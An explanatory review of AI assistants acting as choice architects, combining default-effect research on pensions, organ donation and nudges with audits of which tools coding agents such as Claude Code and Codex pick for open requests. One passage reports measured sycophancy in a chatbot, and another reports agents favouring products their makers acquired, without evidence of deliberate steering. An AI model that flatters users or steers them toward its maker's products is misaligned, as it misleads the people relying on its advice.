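# AI Assistants as Choice Architects: When Suggestions Become Defaults

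## What a default is and how an assistant sets one

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language and can often carry out tasks as well. Users seldom specify every detail of what they want, so the assistant settles the rest. In doing so it takes part in choice architecture, which is the way options are arranged and presented to someone who must choose. Whoever arranges them is the choice architect. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who used it for the deliberate design of a decision environment (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026, *Mecha-nudges for Machines*), though with an assistant the design need not be deliberate.

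A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. Disney World's children's meals, for example, once came with soda and french fries, but now come with juice and a side of fruit or vegetables unless someone asks for something else. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a study found that the change cut calorie consumption by 21 percent.

An assistant does something similar when it answers an open request, one that states a goal but leaves one or more choices unstated. The option the assistant supplies is an advice default if it stands unless the user changes it. If the user replaces it with something else, that is an override.

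### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer building a website types "add user authentication", the code that lets visitors register and log in. The request leaves open whether to use an outside service, an existing library or new code, where to store passwords, and how long a visitor stays logged in.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes several reasons a user might leave these points unstated. The user may be happy with any reasonable choice, may have an answer in mind but not have given it, or may have no answer yet but would reject some options on seeing them. In one common mechanism, which the review calls "default and edit", the system supplies its own value and treats the result as acceptable unless the user changes it. This works well when the user is indifferent, but less well when the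 developer's company has a rule about where passwords are stored. The request is worded the same way in both cases.

The model then fills the gaps. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) measures which tools it picks. Ong and Vikati's company, Amplifying, benchmarks coding tools for software vendors. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (an assistant that carries out actions itself), 100 open prompts, including this one, none of which named a tool. They collected 2,430 responses across three models and four starter projects. In a project built on Next.js, a popular web framework, the library NextAuth.js was the main recommendation in 91 percent of answers about authentication (its "pick rate"). In a Python project, the agent wrote the login code itself every time. Amplifying's *How AI coding agents choose your stack* attributes such picks to a mixture of training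 data, project constraints, vendor influence and the user's own settings.

The agent asked a clarifying question and made no identifiable pick in only 136 of the 2,430 responses. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found much the same in three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. When the researchers removed details from benchmark questions, the agents most often went ahead with no sign of noticing the gaps. When the agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their search terms also drew less on the user's question and more on words found in neither the question nor the retrieved documents, which Wen and colleagues read as a sign that the models were relying on what they had learned in training.

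The user now has a result and little reason to suspect that the assistant made a choice in producing it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why. A reader can spot the competing readings in an ambiguous request, but an underspecified request doesn't show what is missing, and a model can answer it confidently after "silently assigning presumptive values" to whatever it never asked about. Good sourcing doesn't reveal the gap either. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, cited documents supported the agents' claims about as often when the question lacked details as when it was complete, although the answers met the original need less well. Similarly, testing the login page will show the developer that it works, but not that there were other ways to build it.

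Other developers who leave the same choice open tend to get the same tool. When Ong and Vikati worded each request five ways, the pick stayed the same 76 percent of the time on average. Their three models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories within a given programming ecosystem. For the automated testing and release of code, GitHub Actions took 152 of 162 picks. A colleague with a favorite library may set the default for one office, but a widely used model sets it for everyone who leaves that choice open, whether or not anyone at the company behind it meant to. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that their data cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data, so the uniformity is not evidence of a bad pick.

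### Three strengths of advice default

How likely a user is to keep the assistant's pick depends on the form it takes. An assistant asked to "plan a week of dinners" can respond in any of the following ways.

| Strength | What the user receives | If the user does nothing | What an override takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recommendation | "Try a lentil curry on Monday" | Nobody buys or cooks anything | Thinking of another dish |
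| Draft that contains the choice | A seven-day plan with recipes and a shopping list | The curry stays in the plan and its ingredients stay on the list | Noticing the curry, replacing it and correcting the list |
| Action an agent has carried out | A confirmed grocery order | The food arrives and the user pays | Finding out what the agent ordered, canceling it, choosing again and reordering |

A recommendation alone is a default only in a loose sense, because a user who does nothing doesn't get the recommended option. It works as a default for users who decide to act and don't look for alternatives. A draft is closer to the classic case because the assistant's choice is already in the document, and leaving it there takes no effort. If the assistant has already acted, a user who wants something different must first undo the action, and some actions are hard to undo.

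The login page also becomes harder to change at each stage. The developer can ignore the advice to use NextAuth.js with almost no effort. Replacing it in drafted code means rewriting the parts that depend on it. When an agent installs it, "the tool it picks is the tool that ships," as Ong and Vikati write. Once real visitors have registered, a change may also mean moving their accounts.

However, design can make a default easier to override. In June 2026 Amplifying reran its prompts on Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, which wrote its own code more often than its predecessors had. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that in 53 of 163 such builds, the model named a specific product as the later replacement. Typically, it had put its code behind a small interface so that a developer could swap in the product without rewriting the rest.

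### Ease, endorsement and endowment

Psychologists have proposed three ways a default influences choice, which Behavioral Scientist calls ease, endorsement and endowment. Ease means that keeping the default takes less work than switching. Endorsement means that people read the default as advice from whoever set it. Endowment means that people feel they already have the default option, so giving it up feels like a loss. *Partitioning default effects* (2011) calls these effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence. It concentrated on the last, which had received less experimental attention, and showed in three experiments that it can play a major role.

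The three strengths of advice default should draw on these routes differently. This is an inference from how the routes work, since the default experiments did not involve assistants. A named recommendation works mainly through endorsement, which the assistant states outright. It also offers some ease, by sparing the user a search for alternatives, but hardly any endowment. A draft offers more ease and more endowment. Leaving the curry in the plan takes no work, and a user looking at a complete week of dinners may see any change as spoiling it. Of the three, an action relies most heavily on ease and endowment. It may involve no endorsement at all, since a developer who never learns that the agent chose how long visitors stay logged in cannot take that choice as advice.

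Ease alone does not explain why defaults work. The Behavioral Scientist article draws on its authors' meta-analysis of 58 default studies, whose effect sizes varied widely. Defaults designed to trigger endorsement or endowment were more likely to be effective, but the authors report no similar result for ease. Making an advice default easier to override may therefore leave much of its influence in place.

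### The assistant as a default in its own right

An assistant can itself be a default, apart from the options it suggests. Someone who opens the assistant that came with their phone has accepted a default before typing a word. Search engines are a precedent. According to Behavioral Scientist, Google paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars in a single year in connection with its place as the default search engine in Safari and Firefox. Google has since added AI Overviews, its machine-written summaries, to its search platform, and *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a default entry point for finding information.

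The position of the app determines which assistant receives a request, while the advice default shapes the answer, so changing one can leave the other much as it was. A user who switches from a preinstalled assistant to a rival still gets a filled-in answer, and perhaps a similar one. Rienecker and colleagues found that Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, products of competing companies, both favored American brands and destinations.

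### How many people, and for what

OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that the company's products reach more than one billion people a week and 2.5 million businesses. According to the marketing vendor Airefs (2026), OpenAI said at its developer conference on September 29, 2026 that ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users. Airefs also reports that ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for delegating work to agents, have over 35 million weekly users, or about 3 percent of the ChatGPT figure. If these figures are right, most people still encounter advice defaults as recommendations and drafts, and far fewer encounter them as completed actions.

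OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses of ChatGPT. In 2025 data summarized in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, practical guidance, which covers personal advice, ideas and help with everyday tasks, accounted for about 29 percent of interactions, and writing and information-seeking for 24 percent each. Outside work, people mostly ask for information or clarification. At work, they are more than twice as likely as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something, so they are more likely to receive a draft that already contains choices.

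OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the company's public dataset on usage, leaves out business accounts and Codex, so it probably understates technical use. It sorts messages by topic and purpose, which does not show how many were open requests. Still, people are probably handing over more choices. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50 percent more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task.

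### How a suggestion differs from a classic default

A preselected box on a pension form comes without explanation, looks the same to every employee and doesn't change until someone revises the form. An assistant's suggestion differs in all three ways, though less than one might expect.

Unlike a ticked box, a suggestion usually comes with reasons the user can check. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, after talking to another person, or with no advice. The AI advisers shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, and participants rated them more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ across the conditions. Many people already have views on charitable giving, so the result may not carry over to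 choices like a login library, where the user may have no view.

An assistant can also adapt its suggestions to the user, which raises the worry that it may simply follow the user's leaning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of choice that recorded which way people leaned before they consulted an AI. The ordinary chatbot's writing was measurably sycophantic, but on average it made people's choices less polarized. Rienecker and colleagues wrote more than 2,000 product questions to suit different kinds of consumer, from the budget-conscious to the wellness-minded, and found that the models favored certain brands across these groups, so advice that sounds personal can still direct different people to the same few brands.

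Finally, a suggestion can change suddenly when a company updates its model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a test in which a shopping agent chose from an identical catalog before and after an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some products' shares of the agent's purchases fell by about 25 percentage points. Amplifying found changes in software picks too, with a new top pick in 6 of 19 categories between its February and June 2026 studies. The February figures pool three models while the June figures cover only one, so part of that change may come from the difference in models studied.

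Some defaults are more stable. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) compares brand recommendations from OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity in February and September 2026, using the same 250 queries. Brands' shares of recommendations in the two months had a rank correlation of 0.994, and the leading brand in every industry stayed the same. Assistants may recommend established brands more consistently than software tools or individual product listings, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

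## What research on default effects leads one to expect

Most of what researchers know about defaults comes from forms and enrollment rules, where an employer, a government or a shop decided what would happen to people who did nothing. The two best-known studies, one on pensions and one on organ donation, both found large effects, but their headline figures leave out a lot.

### Automatic enrollment in a pension

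Many American employees save for retirement through a 401(k), an account that their employer sponsors and often pays into. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its enrollment rule on April 1, 1998. Until then, employees had to fill out a form or make a phone call to join the plan. From that date, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out.

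In June 1999, 86 percent of employees hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49 percent of those hired in the year before it. This comparison understates the effect, because participation rises with time on the job and the earlier group had been there a year longer. When the earlier group had been at the company for 3 to 15 months, like the newer one, its participation rate was 37 percent.

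The default also shaped how people saved. Unless employees chose otherwise, they contributed 3 percent of their pay, all of it to a money market fund, a conservative investment. Of the new employees, 61 percent kept both the rate and the fund, a combination only about 1 percent of earlier employees had chosen. Most of those who kept it would otherwise have saved nothing in the plan, but some would have saved more. Madrian and Shea estimated that 53 percent of the new employees would have been at the 3 percent rate if the default had only brought in people who would not otherwise have joined. The actual figure was 65 percent, so about one employee in eight would probably have chosen a different rate without the default.

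Participants contributed an average of 4.4 percent of pay with automatic enrollment and 7.4 percent without it. Multiplying these figures by the participation rates gives rough averages for all employees, including nonparticipants, of 3.8 and 2.7 percent, respectively. Participation more than doubled, but saving rose by only about two-fifths. A year later, the employees who had to sign up for themselves had reached about 3.5 percent. In the published version of the paper, quoted in Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011), Madrian and Shea warn that automatic enrollment may even lower total 401(k) savings after a few years.

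Lower-paid employees were the most likely to keep every default setting. Of those earning less than $20,000, 74 percent did so, compared with 30 percent of those earning $70,000 to $79,000. Madrian and Shea attribute the pattern partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the company's default as investment advice.

### Organ donation: consent and transplants

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42 percent chose to be donors, compared with 82 percent when the default was to donate (White, Jiang and Albarracín, *The Limits of Defaults*, 2021). In a third group, which had no default and had to choose, 79 percent agreed to be donors. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can explain little of the gap.

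Nearly all of the effect came from the default of not donating, which lowered the donation rate by 37 points compared with the third group, who chose without a default. The default of donating raised it by only 3 points, which was not a significant difference. A comparison of two opposite defaults will therefore produce a larger effect than a comparison of one default with a free choice. The decisions were also hypothetical, as Kessler and Roth (2025) point out.

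Johnson and Goldstein then looked at real donor registers. In four European countries where people had to opt in, between 4 and 28 percent were registered donors. In countries where they had to opt out, the figure was between 86 and nearly 100 percent. Many people misread this famous comparison. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives*, quotes the behavioral scientist Dan Ariely describing the chart as showing the percentage of people "willing to donate their organs". But in an opt-out country, the figure includes everyone who has never thought about the question. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, call it "apparent agreement".

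The difference in actual donations was much smaller. Using data from 1991 to 2001, and adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the number of deceased donors from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, or about 16 percent. Another team, whose data covered more of Eastern Europe, estimated a rise from 10.8 to 16.9. Registered consent doesn't always lead to a transplant, because families object, doctors hesitate to rely on a default, and some organs match no recipient. Both estimates also rely on comparisons between countries, which differ in ways that no statistical adjustment fully captures. White and colleagues cite later work in which a donation default did not increase donation.

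### How large default effects are, and how much they vary

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), the meta-analysis behind the Behavioral Scientist article, pooled 58 comparisons between opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice, covering 73,675 people. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This measure, Cohen's *d*, puts dollar amounts and yes-or-no answers on a common scale. For yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points.

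Individual results varied widely around that average. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and backfired in two. Chance differences between samples accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation.

In one reversal, White and colleagues report that 52 percent of parents agreed to have their sons vaccinated against human papillomavirus when vaccination was the default, compared with 75 percent when it was not. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which attendance at colonoscopies was 22 percent lower among people who received a preset appointment than among people who had to make their own. The paper also cites a default experiment that researchers repeated with 11 groups of participants. The default worked in ten of them, but the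 effect ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Endorsement and endowment were associated with larger effects and ease was not, according to an analysis based on two coders' ratings of how far each study's design relied on each route. Each one-point step on the 0-to-2 endorsement scale was associated with an effect 0.32 larger, and the presence of endowment with one 0.31 larger. These results deserve some caution because the coders judged the designs rather than what participants thought, and agreed only moderately on endorsement and ease. The endowment result also fell short of significance in a stricter test. Even with these ratings and the study characteristics in the model, more than 90 percent of the remaining variation in effects reflected differences between studies rather than chance.

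Defaults also had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller effects on environmental choices. Behavioral Scientist suggests this is because people care less about many purchases, while environmental views are strong and divided, so more people have a reason to reject whatever default they get.

White and colleagues propose decision time as another explanation for default effects. In their first experiment, 122 people decided whether to give a 10-cent bonus to a children's cancer charity. In later experiments, they set time limits, sometimes of 2 seconds. Across the experiments, defaults worked well when people decided quickly and made little or no difference when they had longer. Two earlier studies had found no effect of time, although neither tested such short decisions. The theory also doesn't easily explain pension enrollment, where employees have months to change their minds and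 most still keep the default.

### The dispute over the average nudge

A nudge is a change to choice architecture that steers people without removing any options. Defaults, reminders and messages about what other people do are all nudges. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) combined 447 effects from 212 publications, covering all kinds of nudges, and reported an average effect size of 0.43.

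Several researchers thought this was too high. Journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, and a small study can usually reach statistical significance only by finding a large effect, so small studies with large effects are overrepresented in the literature. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several models of this bias, giving more weight to those that fit the data better, and the average fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

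In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) rejected both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the extreme results among studies of food choice. The largest effect, 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The smallest, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in their own section. A restaurant could not use the average of these two numbers to predict the effect of either change. One of the pasta researchers replied that the study had not involved a nudge.

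Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging*, a later reanalysis of the same data, objects that the correction models assume true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A curve centered near zero needs about as many negative effects as positive ones, but 91 percent of the observed effects were positive, so the models imply that researchers found many negative effects and never published them. A lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do little, some do a lot and few backfire, fits the data equally well. The reanalysis also estimates that about 72 percent of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repetition.

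Replication Index's case for sizable positive effects is weaker in one respect. It reports that the positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, even in the models where the overall average is near zero. But any wide bell curve centered on zero has a positive half with an average well above zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly what one of the models gives, that average is about 0.4. These figures therefore mostly reflect how much the effects vary and are not separate evidence that nudges work.

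Broader reviews have not settled the matter. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses of behavioral interventions, including financial incentives, and found that correcting for publication bias reduced the average effect size from 0.173 to 0.063. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudges, in which the corrected average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The synthesis found no reliable way to tell which nudges work, and most of the meta-analyses it drew on were of low quality.

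The sides are closer on defaults than on nudges in general:

- **Mertens and colleagues** found that nudges that change the structure of a decision, the group that includes defaults, had larger effects than other kinds of nudge. They also acknowledged that publication bias had probably inflated their overall average.
- **Maier and colleagues** call the evidence on this same group undecided. In their analysis, correcting for bias lowered its average from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the data favored a real average effect by about three to one.
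- **Szaszi and colleagues** name defaults as an exception to their own warning, though their 2025 review stresses that default effects vary as well.
- **Simmons and colleagues** accept that defaults have large effects, and suggest that researchers may not bother to study them because the answer seems obvious.

Replication Index gives no separate estimate for defaults. The suggestion from Simmons and colleagues fits a result in the 2019 meta-analysis, where a standard check for missing studies implied that they had larger effects than the included ones, but that check is unreliable when results vary this much. Trials run by government nudge units generally show small effects, but they cannot settle the question either. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main analysis of those trials left out changes to defaults.

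It is reasonable to conclude that defaults often work and can work very well, but it is much harder to predict how well a particular new default will work.

### Why a large first effect can shrink

Most default studies measure a choice once, soon after people make it. Choi and colleagues looked at what happened afterward at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic escalation or both. Under automatic escalation, an employee's contribution rate rises every year unless the employee opts out. They compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before.

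For each employee they calculated a retirement balance month by month:

*b*ₜ = 1.05^(1/12) × *b*ₜ₋₁ + *c*ₜ(1 + *m*ₜ*v*)/12

Here *b* is the balance as a share of annual salary and *c* is the employee's contribution rate. The employer matches contributions at rate *m*, and the employee keeps a fraction *v* of the match on leaving the firm. A fixed return of 5 percent a year removes the effect of stock market fluctuations. Choi and colleagues then subtracted withdrawals and calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same final balance. The effect of a policy is the difference in this rate between the two groups.

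The estimated effect on saving was 2.6 percent of income when calculated in the style of earlier studies, using first-year contributions and assuming that 85 percent of employees accept escalation. The full calculation gave 0.6 percent, which is 77 percent less. The average effect was also 0.6 percent at firms that introduced only automatic enrollment. Adding escalation to an existing automatic plan raised saving by 0.2 percent.

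Part of the reduction came from employees with no default, who raised their own contributions faster than the automatically enrolled employees did. Other employees opted out of escalation. In a wider sample of 21 firms, 43 percent of employees accepted the first scheduled increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third.

Job changes removed much of the rest. Between 43 and 90 percent of employees at the nine firms left within five years, many before they could keep all of their employer's matching payments. Those who left cashed out 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

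Nine firms are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people who leave behave the same way in their next job. A larger share of people, 60 to 63 percent, also accepted escalation in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. But when Choi and colleagues substituted the Vanguard rates, the estimate at the firms with escalation rose by only 0.4 percent of income.

The share of people who initially accept a default therefore differs from its lasting effect, which is how much their eventual outcomes differ from what they would have been without it. That effect can shrink even if nobody overrides the default. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, participation was 49 percentage points higher among automatically enrolled employees than among those who had to sign up, at equal time on the job. The gap would fall to 37 points a year later even if every automatically enrolled employee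 stayed in the plan, because more of the others had signed up by then. People can also accept a default for years and lose most of its benefit in one later decision, as employees do when they cash out their retirement savings.

### What to expect from AI assistants

The 27-point average is a poor forecast of how much an assistant's suggestions will affect choices. It comes from comparing opposite defaults, usually on a yes-or-no question. An assistant picks from many options, and without its suggestion the user might have searched, asked a colleague or used another assistant. Users have also asked for help, unlike new employees filling in a pension form. The older research is more useful for predicting where advice defaults will be strong or weak and how long they will last.

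Users will probably override an assistant's suggestions least often when they have no settled preference. For example, a developer with no opinion about login libraries is more likely to keep the suggested one than a developer who has used three of them. A researcher could test this by asking users what they prefer, and how strongly, before they see a suggestion. If people with strong preferences kept the assistant's pick as often as people without them, the comparison with consumer and environmental defaults would be misleading.

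Trust should also matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that defaults lose force when people distrust whoever set them, and White and colleagues list a consumer study in which defaults backfired among skeptical buyers. Learning that a vendor had paid for a recommendation should therefore weaken its influence, though merely learning that the assistant had made a choice might not. According to the review *Emotion Beyond Bias*, people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they are told about the nudge.

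The same suggestion may help some users and lead others to worse choices. Automatic enrollment led many people to save who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it also left some savers at a default rate lower than the one they would have chosen. An assistant's usual suggestion could likewise improve beginners' work while drawing experts away from options better suited to the task. An average across all users could hide both effects, so a test should compare beginners and experts separately with similar people who chose without the assistant.

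Haste may strengthen advice defaults, though the evidence is more mixed. If White and colleagues are right, a user who clicks quickly through an agent's requests for approval will keep more of the agent's choices than one who stops to read the plan. Researchers could vary the time available and see whether the difference appears in decisions that take more than a few seconds.

The pension results are least useful for predicting how long the effect will last. A company enrolls an employee once, and the default's influence weakens as employees who weren't enrolled automatically sign up themselves. An assistant can suggest the same default every time a user makes a similar request, which may stop the effect from fading. Some choices also become harder to reverse as people build on them. For example, a suggested database may stay in place for the life of the product, while a suggested dinner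 should have little influence on what someone cooks months later. Testing how long the effect lasts would require measuring users' choices at least twice, when they accept the suggestion and again months later, and comparing them with a group that received a different suggestion or none.

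## Finding out what an assistant suggests when the choice is left open

To measure how far people follow an assistant's suggestions, researchers first have to know what it usually suggests. One conversation can't show this, because the same request may get a different answer next time. In an audit, researchers give the assistant many versions of a request that leaves the choice open and count how often each answer appears.

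### The procedure

1. **Choose a domain** in which users often leave the choice open and the answers fall into distinct options, such as databases or hotel chains.
2. **Write open requests** that name no option. "I need a database, what should I use" qualifies, but "should I use PostgreSQL" does not.
3. **Vary the wording and the context** separately. Context includes the project an agent is working in, the language of the request and what the user says about themselves.
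4. **Repeat each request** several times, always in a fresh session.
5. **Extract the main pick** from each answer, using a rule written in advance for answers that name several options or none. For an agent, record what it did as well as what it wrote.
6. **Report each option's pick rate** with an interval, and say how many answers contained no clear pick.

Recording actions matters because models don't always use what they recommend. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues asked eight language models to rank the best programming languages for five kinds of project and, separately, to write the initial code. The language a model ranked first was also the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

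### Claude Code's picks, step by step

Ong and Vikati followed roughly this procedure in their February 2026 study of Claude Code. Their 100 prompts covered 20 categories of software tool, with five wordings for each. Some categories did not suit some of the four starter projects, which left 270 combinations of request and project. Three models answered each combination three times, producing the 2,430 responses. Ong and Vikati restored the project to its original state after every prompt so no answer could build on an earlier one.

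Another Claude Code process then read each response and extracted the main recommendation. It found a main recommendation in 2,073 responses, or 85 percent. The table shows the results for databases and for CI/CD, the automated testing and release of code.

| Category | Main picks | Leader's pick rate (95% interval) | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI/CD | GitHub Actions 152, Vercel CI 10 | 93.8% (89.0–96.6%) | 1.1 |
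| Databases | PostgreSQL 73, Supabase 30, SQLite 20, others 2 | 58.4% (49.6–66.7%) | 2.4 |

The intervals are Wilson intervals, which work better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when samples are small or a share is close to 0 or 100 percent. If an option is the main pick in a share *p* of *n* answers, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

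The effective number of options measures how spread out the picks are. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

- CI/CD: 1 / (0.938² + 0.062²) = 1.1
- Databases: 1 / (0.584² + 0.240² + 0.160² + 0.016²) = 2.4

The database picks were therefore about as varied as if 2.4 tools had been equally common, while CI/CD effectively had one option.

Even an effective number of 2.4 overstates the variety a particular developer would see, because it combines different kinds of project. In the Next.js project, PostgreSQL made up 90 percent of database picks, which implies an effective number of about 1.2. In the Python project, PostgreSQL made up 77 percent, which implies an effective number between 1.5 and 1.7. In the third project, which ran entirely in the user's browser, Supabase made up 70 percent, which implies one between 1.7 and 2.0. An audit should report each context separately before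 combining them.

Changing the wording and repeating the request test different things. In Ong and Vikati's tests, agreement across wordings averaged 76 percent and was 100 percent for CI/CD and databases. When they repeated an identical request, all three runs agreed 73 percent of the time. For package managers, the programs that install other people's code, identical requests agreed 93 percent of the time, but only three of the five wordings led to the same tool. Testing a single wording would have made that choice seem much more consistent than it was.

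The published intervals are probably too narrow for a similar reason. The 162 CI/CD picks came from only 20 combinations of wording and project, each asked nine times. The formula treats them as 162 independent answers, so it understates how much the result might change with new wordings or projects.

The choice of denominator can matter more than the confidence interval. For feature flags, the switches that turn a feature on for some users, Claude Code wrote its own system in 55 of the 80 answers with a clear pick, or 69 percent. Out of all 135 answers, that is 41 percent. The first figure is how often the agent builds its own system when it makes a clear pick, and the second is how often a developer who asks will get custom code.

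### A newer model and a rival agent

Amplifying gave Claude Fable 5 the same requests three times each and found a clear pick in 761 of 810 responses. GitHub Actions accounted for all 55 CI/CD picks (Wilson interval 93 to 100 percent), and PostgreSQL for 24 of 45 database picks, or 53 percent (39 to 67 percent). Both intervals overlap the February ones, so neither result is good evidence of a change.

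Custom code's share of picks rose from 12 percent across the three February models to 21.4 percent with Fable 5 and 20.5 percent with Opus 4.8, another new Anthropic model. In caching (storing results for reuse), Redis had been the top pick, with 42 percent, but Fable 5 wrote its own cache in 16 of 28 picks.

In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) compared two companies' agents by giving Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex the same 60 prompts across 12 categories and five projects. The agents had the same top pick in seven categories. In six of those it was custom code, and the only product they agreed on was Grafana, for collecting logs.

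Two of the gaps in pick rates involved products that the agents' own makers had acquired. Codex picked OpenAI's Statsig in 20 of 75 answers about feature flags. Claude Code never picked it but mentioned it in 21 answers, so unfamiliarity can't explain the gap. Claude Code picked Anthropic's Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, in 19 of 30 answers, compared with 4 of 30 for Codex. Even with so few answers, the Wilson intervals for Bun don't overlap (46 to 78 percent for Claude Code and 5 to 30 percent for Codex). But Ong warns that the pattern doesn't show deliberate steering, since documentation and training data could also produce it.

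Neither agent's choices are consistently more concentrated than the other's. The full shares in the slides Amplifying published with the comparison give an effective number of 3.2 for Codex and 6.4 for Claude Code for services that run code close to users. For text messages and push notifications, the order reverses, with 4.9 for Codex and 2.5 for Claude Code.

These studies covered only small, new projects, most of them web applications, and the prompts left out the preferences and constraints that real developers bring. Counting an assistant's picks also does not show whether developers keep them.

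Amplifying also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells vendors a product that tests whether changes to their documentation alter what agents do, so it gains if vendors believe that agents control their market. The February report tells vendors that a tool the agent doesn't pick is "invisible", yet Netlify, which won no picks for deployment, appeared 67 times as a recommended alternative. Amplifying has published the February responses, extractions and code, so others can recount the picks.

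### Why studies of software libraries seem to disagree

A library is a package of ready-made code that a program can import. Twist and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python tasks that needed an external library but didn't name one. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, although more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

That comparison is weaker evidence of narrow preferences than it seems, because the reference solutions to the same tasks use only 34 libraries. The models' specific choices of libraries are better evidence. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. When Twist and colleagues asked each model 100 times for the initial code of a web server, 88 percent of all responses used Flask, released in 2010, and only 9 percent used FastAPI,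 a newer alternative whose following was growing faster.

Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found what looks like the opposite. They examined 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five coding agents and counted 3,988 distinct external libraries. They suggest that access to a whole project and more freedom to act lead agents to use a wider range of libraries.

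Much of the variety may come from the projects themselves. The pull requests covered 1,832 existing repositories in four languages, and an agent will often import libraries the project already uses. Only 345 pull requests, or 1.3 percent, added a library the project did not already list as a dependency, and even then the person giving the instructions may have named it. Twist and Zhang also found 1,119 different libraries among 2,128 additions, but much of that diversity came from a few pull requests that set up entire projects.

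A count of distinct libraries is also a poor measure of concentration. An agent that picked one library 940 times and 60 others once each would have used 61 libraries, but the effective number would be only 1.1. In the pull requests, the testing library pytest appeared in 812 of the 1,914 Python changes that imported anything external, or 42 percent.

The two results are compatible because models can strongly favor one option when they start from nothing and still use thousands of libraries across projects that people have already shaped. To separate the explanations, a researcher could give an agent the same task in an established project, in a copy with the relevant library removed, and in an empty folder.

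### An audit of brands and places

The same method works for consumer advice, although extracting a single pick is harder when answers are lists. Rienecker and colleagues used GPT-4o to write product and travel questions, 23 for each of nine types of consumer in ten topics. They asked the questions in fresh chats with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. GPT-4o then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer five times, and the researchers kept the options that appeared in the most attempts. A person merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France".

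For each topic, the researchers reported how often a model's favorite appeared anywhere in its top five. Samsung appeared in 97 percent of GPT-4o's answers about smartphones, Tesla in 92 percent of those about electric cars, and Marriott in 77 percent of those about hotel chains. Answers about weekend getaways varied more. GPT-4o's favorite was Portland, at 28 percent, Gemini's was Asheville, at 31 percent, and DeepSeek's was Paris, at 51 percent.

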